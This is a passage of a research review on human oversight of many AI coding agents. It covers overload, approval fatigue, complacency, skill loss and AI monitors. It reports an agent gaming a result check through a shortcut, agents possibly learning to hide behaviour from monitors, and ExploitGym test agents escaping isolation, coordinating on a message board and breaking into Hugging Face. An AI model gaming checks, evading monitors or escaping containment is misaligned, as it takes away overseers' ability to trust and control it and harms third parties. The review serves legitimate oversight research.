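The error figures are respondents' own unchecked ratings of how often they made mistakes, so The Decoder's phrase "39 percent more major errors" overstates what the survey can show. The figures for separate professions are also uncertain, since 14 per cent of 1,488 is only about 208 people, or fewer if some respondents didn't use AI. BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI.

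#### Three tools or three agents?

Accounts of the survey differ on whether its most quoted finding is about AI tools or agents. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people felt more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more. Search Engine Journal and The Decoder also give the limit in tools, but Alberto, in *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain*, writes that the decline began with four or more agents running at once.

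The BCG survey seems to have counted tools rather than agents, since three of the four accounts agree on this and the survey covered workers in all kinds of jobs, including law and human resources. The two counts can be very different. The programmer with five sessions of one coding agent uses one tool. A marketing manager who uses a chatbot, an image generator, a transcription program and a writing assistant uses four tools and may have no agents. The survey therefore does not directly support a rule that a person should supervise at most three agents, although three is close to Osmani's limit and to the number that most of the developers at Microsoft said they ran.

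### Ways to lower the load

Advice on how to avoid overload is easier to find than tests of that advice. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) distinguishes the work software engineers do to check and repair what AI produces from the mental strain of choosing among its many suggestions. The column, published in June, is based on a quick review of seven blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners and one academic paper, all from the summer of 2025. All the sources except the academic paper discuss the work of checking, but only that paper and one blog post discuss mental overload.

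In a column, Gəruslu recommends setting aside fixed periods for reviewing AI output, limiting the number of times one re-prompts a model before doing the work by hand, and alternating between tasks with and without AI. Engineers in three joint projects with companies in the UK, Türkiye and Azerbaijan have tried such rules, and Gəruslu reports that separating generation from review reduced their context switching. The column gives no measurements and doesn't specifically cover running several agents, so its rules are best treated as reasonable suggestions.

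The table compares these and other methods.

| Method | How it should help | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer open tasks | There are fewer goals to remember and fewer agents to worry about | Less work runs in parallel | Practitioners' reports |
| Fixed review times | The operator switches less often | Finished agents wait longer | Practitioners' reports |
| Written briefs | Agents need fewer answers during the work | Writing takes time and thought | Practitioners' reports, and tests of the agents' success |
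| Batched questions | One switch serves several questions | Early questions wait for later ones | Very little direct testing |
| Rules for when to ask | Agents stop asking what they could find out themselves | Some wrong guesses | Experiments with simulated users |

Operators can also lighten their mental workload without running fewer agents. With ParallelPilot, people reported less switching even though they ran more agents. Osmani suggests making each task smaller before cutting the number of agents. He also advises operators to start with one fewer agent than feels right, and to stop adding more when they become less confident about what they are accepting.

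Fixed review times work best if the tasks fit them. Suppose the programmer looks at her agents only on the hour. An agent that finishes in 20 minutes is idle for the next 40, but one with a 55-minute task is idle for only five. Osmani therefore chooses a session length first and then finds tasks that fit it. He says this also relieves some of the anxiety, because he checks the agents when the session ends instead of whenever he starts to worry. According to Rogelberg, Berkeley researchers who studied a 200-person technology company for eight months found that AI had intensified people's work, and they recommended keeping AI tasks to a set part of the day.

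Writing a brief moves some of the effort to the beginning, when the operator has only one task in mind. Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that a brief also helps the agent, since models did better when they received the whole task at once. But their experiments didn't measure whether writing a brief reduced a person's workload over the whole day.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that lacks information can ask for it or make an assumption and continue. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different times. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it partway through the agent's work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions.

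| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

When the goal is missing, the agent hasn't been told what to produce, and when an input is missing, it hasn't been told which data to use. Answers about the goal helped most at the very beginning, because everything the agent does depends on the goal. In tasks this short, the first 10 per cent of the work is only one or two actions. Answers about inputs also helped most at the beginning and made little difference after that. Some of these averages cover very few tasks, so small differences may be due to chance.

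The paper concludes that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but its results include an exception. Agents that began repairing code without knowing one of the task's rules succeeded 56 per cent of the time if they never learned the missing rule and 68 per cent if they learned it after 90 per cent of the work. Late corrections may therefore be worthwhile when the agent can still change what it has done.

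By default, the models in the study asked questions at poor times. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23 per cent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Newer models may do better.

The experiment measured the agents' success, not the load on a person, but early questions should be easier for an operator too. If the sales-report agent had asked about closed accounts in its first few minutes, the programmer would still have had the ticket in mind. Instead, it asked after 20 minutes, while she was reviewing passwords.

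#### Limiting the number of questions

Agents can also ask too much. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested an interruption budget, a limit on how many questions an agent may ask during a task. They also estimated how much of the user's attention each question takes:

cost = 1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

Here *r* (0 to 20) is how easy the question is to read and answer, and *v* (0 to 10) is how valuable the answer is likely to be. A language model assigns both scores. An answer has little value if the user has already given it or the agent could look it up.

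Suppose the question about closed accounts scores 18 for ease and 9 for value. The formula puts its effort at 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A long paragraph from the agent asking which file produces the sales report might score 12 for ease and 1 for value, for an effort of 2.3. A simple count would treat the two questions as equal. When human judges compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with the formula about which took more effort 75 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

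The researchers tested eight models on customer service and five on research questions. The table shows task reward and attention cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Customer service: reward | Customer service: cost | Research: reward | Research: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 19.0 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 15.8 |
| Interruption budget | 44.7 | 13.7 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
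| Budget, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 28.7 | 15.1 |

In customer service, limiting the agent to one to three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward. Limits were less useful in research, where the user held up to 20 clues and revealed one per question. There, telling the agent to ask sparingly took about as much of the user's attention as a limit did and earned a higher reward. An operator could reasonably start with that instruction and set a limit only if an agent still asks too many questions.

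In the last method, the model checks each question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the agent's findings before sending it. The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or drops it. Checking questions without the record lowered the reward. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward as any other model for the same demand on the user's attention.

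Zhang and colleagues didn't test batching directly, and their formula treats several questions in one message as harder to answer than a single question. But one message scores at most 3 for the attention it demands, and three separate messages score at least 3 in total. By this measure, combining three or more questions never takes more attention than asking them separately. Combining two usually takes less, unless the combined message is very confusing. The formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting to collect its questions, so batching suits questions the agent can foresee at the start better than ones that come up during the work.

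#### When an agent should stop regardless

An agent shouldn't skip a necessary check because it has used up its questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't count confirmations required by the service's own rules against the question budget. Developers seem to want a similar exception. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Preferences also reflected past problems. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63 per cent wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

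For less serious matters, the agent can make an assumption that is easy to reverse, write it down and continue. The sales-report agent could include the closed accounts, say so in a note, and let the programmer decide during her review whether to keep them. That would spare her a switch, but only if she reads the note.

The users in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues were language models with no other task to return to. The researchers' formula penalizes a question equally whether it reaches an operator between reviews or during one. Adamczyk and Bailey's results suggest that a person would find a question during a review much more disruptive.

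## Complacency and loss of skill in people who supervise agents

An operator can miss an agent's mistake even when she is rested and has plenty of time. If the last hundred code changes she reviewed were fine, she may skim the next one because she expects it to be fine. Checking an automated system too little because it usually works is called automation complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a system's advice over one's own judgement, or to assume that all is well because the system hasn't raised an alarm.

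For example, suppose the agent on the sales report sends a message that its totals match those in the old report. If the programmer doesn't open the totals, she may be complacent. She shows automation bias if she opens them, sees one that looks too low, and decides that she must be misremembering because the agent has checked.

Linda Skitka and colleagues measured one form of this bias in a flight simulator in 1999. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that people in the study who had an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to point out, while people without an aid missed 3 per cent. The comparison covers only the aid's failures, so it doesn't show that people did worse overall with the aid.

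Overload is a different problem from complacency, because an overloaded operator would check the work if she had the time or energy. Giving her less to do should therefore help. An operator whose trust is reasonable checks less only where the effort of checking outweighs the harm it would prevent, so her trust isn't a problem. Complacency, overload and reasonable trust can all look the same in a log, as a change that someone approved within seconds. To tell them apart, one has to know how reliable the agent is, how much harm a mistake causes, and what else the operator had to do.

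### One serious error in 200

Suppose the programmer's agents produce 1,000 changes and one in 200 is seriously wrong. She needs 15 minutes to review a change, and she spots four out of five of the serious errors in the changes she reviews.

| What she reviews | Time | Serious errors she reads | Serious errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 250 hours | 5 | 4 |
| A random tenth | 25 hours | 0.5 | 0.4 |
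| The riskiest fifth, if it contains four of the five errors | 50 hours | 4 | 3.2 |

Full checking takes 62.5 hours for each error caught. If a serious error takes 20 hours to repair, the operator would save time by letting the errors through and repairing them later. But 62.5 hours of checking is worthwhile if an error could delete customers' records.

Random sampling also takes 62.5 hours per error caught, so it is no more efficient than full checking. It is useful for finding out how reliable the agents are. If a new model made serious errors in one change out of 20, a random sample of 100 changes would include at least one with probability

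1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Reviewing the riskiest changes is much more efficient, but only if she can tell which ones they are.

If an operator reviews 20 changes a day and 0.5% of them contain a serious error, she encounters one about every ten working days. The probability that 200 changes in a row contain none is 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. During such a stretch, careful and careless reading produce the same result. When she does miss an error, she counts the change as good, so the agents seem more reliable than they are until the error turns up.

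### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make a human operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. The table lists the steps of her argument and how well each applies to a programmer who uses coding agents.

| Bainbridge's premise | Application to coding agents |
|---|---|
| Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails | Applies well, since the agents write the code and she reviews it and deals with whatever they can't do |
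| People can't watch for rare events for long | Applies in part, because she reads finished work at her own pace instead of watching a dial |
| Skills fade without use | Probably applies to writing code, but reviewing gives her some practice in reading it |
| Taking over requires an up-to-date picture of the system, which takes time to build | Applies, but a stopped agent can usually wait for her, and a chemical reaction can't |
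| The failures left to people are the unusual and difficult ones | Applies more as agents improve |

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She also pointed out that many operators of her time had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. The engineers who now supervise coding agents mostly learned to program without them.

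Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In typical experiments, people who only monitored an automated system noticed most of its failures, but people who also did other tasks by hand missed many more because they had moved their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

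An operator with several agents nearly always has competing tasks. If one agent has asked a question and another has reported that its tests pass, the question will get her attention. Complacency is different from overload, but a busy operator is more likely to be complacent about the agent that seems to be doing well.

### What people approve

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. People can see so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a similar problem with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It paused so often for minor faults that operators got into the habit of pressing a key to continue, and they did so during some of the software failures that gave patients massive overdoses.

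Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If 199 commands in 200 were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent of them. The rejected plans are also weak evidence of careful checking, since a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Researchers can't measure whether people notice danger without knowing which requests are dangerous.

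Anthropic tested for complacency in 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

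The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation for the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests, or may not have recognised the danger. They were also working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

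Approving every command is also impractical with a large group of agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) notes that manual approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

### Selective supervision or too little checking?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving each step to interrupting when necessary, and interprets this as a sign that they are still supervising actively.

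Some of the company's other data fit this interpretation. Between August and December 2025, its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can accompany better results, at least when the agent is improving.

The agent also helps decide when it needs a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons for Claude Code's stops and for users' interruptions, as classified by Claude.

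| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
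| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

However, an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. A user who would easily notice a stuck agent could still miss a wrong total in a sales report. The agent's questions don't solve this problem either, because an agent that has confidently misread its ticket has no reason to ask. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

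People also seem to be involved less often in harder work. On Anthropic's public interface, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical in long tasks, and that experienced users may set more of the complex ones. Both are plausible, but neither shows that the remaining supervision is enough. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many serious mistakes new and experienced users let through, which the study didn't measure.

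#### Reviewers who approve more over time

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The 11,429 reviews came from public GitHub projects over about seven months of 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
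| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision.)

In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' about 10 percentage points more often, so they had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes stayed about the same size.

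Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers comment less when they find less wrong. The agents were updated during the period, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. Approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation. Still, reviewers who also assign the tasks may have learned with experience which ones to give an agent.

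The change was also modest, at a quarter of a standard deviation according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of reviews. The paper suggests that the change may be too small to show up in the wording of reviewers' comments, half of which contain no more than 11 words. Even in their last reviews, people approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests, so their approval was far less automatic than users' approval of permission requests.

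### An argument and a laboratory

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and neither advance testing nor checking the final output will catch every mistake, so someone has to supervise them while they work. This supervision requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and expertise in the task. According to the paper, long use of automated systems weakens all three.

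Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate agents. If tired operators approve any work that comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may favour agents that write such summaries, which would make mistakes even harder to notice.

This position paper, published in August 2026, contains no new experiment. Decades of research on automation support its claim about attention, but much of the evidence on thinking and skill comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and not from people who supervised agents for months. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and don't report seeing it happen.

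They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they say, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This shows that supervising agents is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't learn to do it. The experienced Claude Code users may be an early example of people learning it.

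Mitchell and colleagues think better displays and explanations would help but may not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and an inattentive reader may trust them too much. Experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support this view, since people using the improved interface were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, provides some direct observation from fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

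In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

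The lead researcher on the project also described a mistake that can go unnoticed in a reasonable-looking graph. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs without an error, but a label marking that a fly's leg is on the ground is now attached to the wrong moment.

Passi and Singh infer from such cases that a person can supervise an agent properly only if she understands it, can see what it did and can control it, and that the companies that build and deploy agents have to make this possible. The cases support this well. The report also claims that more reliable agents are harder to supervise because people become complacent, but the fieldwork didn't measure this. The team's job was to find faults in finished runs, so its members had good reason to stay alert. Passi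 also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.

### Learning less with an AI assistant

The best controlled evidence on programmers' skills concerns learning new ones. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 developers into two groups. More than half of each group had at least seven years of coding experience. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, but only one group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what a piece of Trio code does and why it fails.

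The group with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower and was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's better scores to the errors those developers had to fix themselves.

How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of working. In three of them, developers stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and average quiz scores were between 65 and 86 per cent. In the other three, the averages were between 24 and 39 per cent. However, the six groups were very small because they came from only one half of a 52-person study. Developers also chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

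The experiment tested a chat assistant rather than an agent. The developers typed questions to GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions but didn't work through the task by itself for hours. An agent leaves its operator with even less to do, so she may learn less. But an operator who reviews agents' code every day may learn things that a 35-minute task can't show.

The study also can't show that people lose skills they already have. A programmer who has never used Trio has no skill with it to lose, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, not after months of disuse. Research on airline pilots provides closer evidence. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to fly by hand had largely survived years of automated flying, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's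 position without the usual map display. If the same is true of programmers, those who supervise agents for a year may still be able to write a function but find it harder to keep a whole program in mind. This is a guess, and there seems to be no controlled study of experienced programmers before and after long periods of supervising agents.

### Remedies

Complacency and loss of skill need different remedies. Planted errors can show whether a supervisor is paying attention, but they won't teach her how the sales report works. Most of the remedies below come from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested on people who supervise AI agents.

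**Sampling.** The programmer can combine two of the methods in the table above. If she reads the riskiest 200 changes and a random tenth of the other 800, she reviews 280 changes in 70 hours. Those changes contain, on average, 4.1 of the five serious errors. She can use the random part to check whether she is right about which changes are risky. A sample should cover the agent's method as well as its result, because the fruit-fly analysis would have passed a check of its result alone.

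**Planted test errors.** A colleague can slip known errors into the work for the programmer to find. With ten planted errors for every 200 real changes, she reads about one error a day instead of one every ten days, so she has more reason to stay alert. The ten extra reviews take 2.5 hours, and someone has to write the errors and make sure none reaches customers. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

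The results also give a rough estimate of how many errors she misses. If she finds seven of the ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining.

**Rotation.** Yu and colleagues recommend dividing up the reviews of agents' code so that no one does too many, and having a second person check some of the work after a long run of approvals. New reviewers in their data approved less, but nobody knows whether they also found more faults. A new reviewer hasn't formed the habit of approving, but may not know enough to spot a mistake. In the running example, someone who had never heard from the auditors would see nothing wrong with a report that left out closed accounts. Adding a second check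 is probably safer because it keeps the first reviewer's knowledge.

Before reading the agent's answer, the operator can write down what she expects, such as a rough total for the sales report. The agent's figure is then less likely to influence her, so this method addresses automation bias more than complacency. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so operators may stop using the method unless their employers give them time for it.

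**Fewer and larger decisions.** An operator who approves one plan instead of fifty commands has more reason to read it, and users reject plans far more often than commands. But a plan shows only what the agent intends to do, and the fruit-fly agent could have presented a good plan and still taken its shortcut. The operator therefore still needs to check some of the finished work and to stop the agent before it does anything irreversible.

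**Practice without AI.** A programmer can keep up her skills by regularly doing some tasks herself, such as fixing one ticket a week, preferably in a part of the program where she often has to judge agents' work. This directly addresses Bainbridge's point that skills decline with disuse, but it takes time, and no study has established how much practice is enough. Asking agents to explain their code takes less time, and Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that it may help people learn, but it is less likely than practice to maintain the ability to fix a fault without help.

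Employers can undermine all of these remedies if they reward people only for the number of changes they merge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and rewarding good supervision. They also suggest monitoring whether reviews get shorter or operators disagree with agents less often. However, they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Operators who know that their employer measures review time can also leave a change open without reading it.

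## Handing supervision to AI, and overseeing the group as a whole

An operator with a thousand agents can't review even a tenth of their work, so something, often another AI system, has to choose what she looks at. She also has to catch problems that arise between agents, which she could miss even if she read several agents' histories in full.

### Approval, exceptions and results

With approval of each action, an agent waits for a person's permission before it acts. With supervision by exception, agents act on their own and a person steps in when something looks wrong. With supervision by results, the person leaves the agents alone and judges the finished work.

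| Form of oversight | What the person must know | How quickly she must act | Whether she can stop the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | What the action will do and why the agent wants it | In her own time, while the agent waits | Yes, by not answering, but only if every harmful action needs permission |
| Supervision by exception | What normal work looks like, and enough about this case to judge it | Before the agent does harm | Only if she has a control that reaches every agent |
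| Supervision by results | What a correct result looks like and how to test it | Before anyone uses the result | She can reject the work, but not undo what the agents did on the way |

Approval offers the most control in theory, but the operator can't keep up with the requests as the group grows. If 100 agents each ask for permission every five minutes, she gets 20 requests a minute and has three seconds for each. She also controls only the actions that need permission. If agents can write to a shared file without asking, they can exchange messages there even if she refuses every request.

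Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* describes supervision by exception as moving a person from "in" the loop to "on" it. The article ranks agents by how hard they are to follow and how much harm they can do. An agent that sorts one person's email ranks fairly low on both, while one that arranges payments with other companies' agents ranks high on both, so it most needs human supervision and is the hardest for a person to keep up with. The article proposes a separate system that turns the agents' activity into warnings, as factory safety systems do.

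Handling only the exceptions can be tiring. destinationCRM's *Bots Get Agency, You Get Monitored* warns that the worker becomes a "human exception queue", handling hard cases all day without the easy ones that used to give her a break. It is an opinion column without data, but Bainbridge predicted much the same for plant operators.

Supervision by results is closest to what many operators want. In *Nobody wants agents*, the programmer Kent Beck describes trying a tool with one agent to coordinate, one to write code and one to check it. He noticed that he was watching which agent was doing what and wondering when to interrupt, when all he wanted was for his program to change. But judging only the result requires good tests. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* argues that the quality of a company's verification determines how much agent work it can absorb. Even good tests reveal little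 about how an agent did the work. The sales report could have perfect totals even if the agent copied customers' records to a public website while calculating them.

The programmer can combine these three approaches. She might judge the help page by its result, let a monitor watch the agents on the login page, and require permission for anything that deletes customer data.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

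Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

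Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Supervision by exception seems compatible with the article if the warnings are good and the stop button works. Supervision by results alone seems incompatible, because a person who sees only finished work can't interrupt it. Approving each action could also fall short if the operator has stopped reading the requests. The article also appears to be written for a single system. An operator could have a working stop button for each of a thousand sessions but have no quick way to stop them all.

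These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Most coding agents fall outside both groups. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, even if it had been in force.

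### How an AI monitor works

Suppose the agent on the sales report opens a file of customers' passwords. A monitor could bring this to the programmer's attention as follows:

1. The harness records the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning where that is available.
2. The monitor, which is another model, reads the latest part of this record. Its instructions describe what counts as a problem, such as opening files unrelated to the ticket.
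3. It gives that part a score, say 85 out of 100, or writes a short summary.
4. A program compares the score with a threshold that a person has chosen. Cases above the threshold go to the programmer, perhaps after a stronger model has looked at them.
5. She opens the evidence and decides whether to let the agent continue, correct it or stop it.

The timing of the second step determines what the monitor can do. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that read each session after it had ended. Such a monitor can reveal that an agent misbehaved, but it can't interrupt the agent.

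#### 10,000 events, 10 of them serious

Suppose a group of agents produces 10,000 events and 10 of them are serious. The monitor detects 90 per cent of serious events and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags

10 × 0.9 = 9 serious events and 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless ones.

The operator receives about 109 alerts. At five minutes each, they take her about nine hours to review, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000 events. But only one alert in twelve is real, and people who dismiss that many false alarms easily become complacent.

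She could change the arrangement in several ways.

| Arrangement | Serious events flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 100 | 9 hours |
| The same monitor with a lower threshold (99% detection, 5% false alarms) | 9.9 | 500 | 42 hours |
| A second model filters the alerts, keeping 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones | 8.1 | 10 | 1.5 hours |
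| Two monitors read everything, and an alert from either counts | 9.9 | 199 | 17 hours |

Lowering the threshold catches almost one more serious event and takes 33 more hours. Filtering the alerts makes her job far easier, and nearly half of the alerts that reach her are now real, but the system misses 1.9 serious events instead of one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a missed event can do. If it can delete a customer database, the 42 hours may be worthwhile.

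The operator won't learn about serious events the monitor misses unless she looks for them. If the group produces 10,000 events a day, she could have someone check a random 5 per cent of the roughly 9,900 that the monitor didn't flag. The monitor misses about one serious event a day, so each day's sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. Over 100 days, though, the samples should include about five of the roughly 100 missed events, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often the monitor misses one.

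#### Errors the monitor shares

The last row of the table assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same events, the system still catches nine.

A monitor can also share errors with the agents it watches. In the login example, the password agent treated comparing each password twice as harmless, and a monitor built on the same model would probably do the same. Using a different model should help, though different companies' models are trained on much of the same text and may make some of the same errors. How often a monitor and an agent make the same error matters to anyone who relies on this method, but developers rarely publish such figures.

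SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) proposes a separation of powers in which no AI system monitors itself, people set the rules and thresholds, and every action is recorded so that someone can inspect and reverse it. Emre Kazim, who wrote the article, co-founded a company that sells AI governance software, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The separation is still sensible, but it protects better against a monitor with a stake in the result than against one that makes the same mistake as the agent.

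A monitor also depends on the record it reads. If agents learn which behaviour triggers an alert, they may learn to hide the behaviour instead of avoiding it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats this as a separate problem.

### What no single transcript shows

A transcript is the full record of one agent's run. Some problems are visible only when several transcripts are read together, as when two changes to the login page, harmless on their own, combined to lock customers out early.

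Suppose 1,000 agents each download the records of ten customers, and each has a plausible reason, such as testing the sales report. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time would give every download a low suspicion score, even though together the agents have copied the details of 10,000 customers. A simple count of downloads across the group would immediately reveal this total, which doesn't appear in any single transcript.

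Several agents can also each carry out part of a harmful act. One finds a password, another posts it where others can read it, and a third uses it without knowing where it came from. The agents don't need to run at the same time, because one can leave a file that another finds a week later.

To catch such problems, a monitor has to read the shared state as well as the transcripts. It has to track which agents write to which files, how many agents use a service, and whether agents that should have no contact are reacting to each other. These checks are harder to specify than a list of forbidden commands, since a group can find a way to communicate that nobody thought to watch.

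### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent its own task and was supposed to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Some of them found each other anyway, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

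OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need more than 190 hours to read the whole board.

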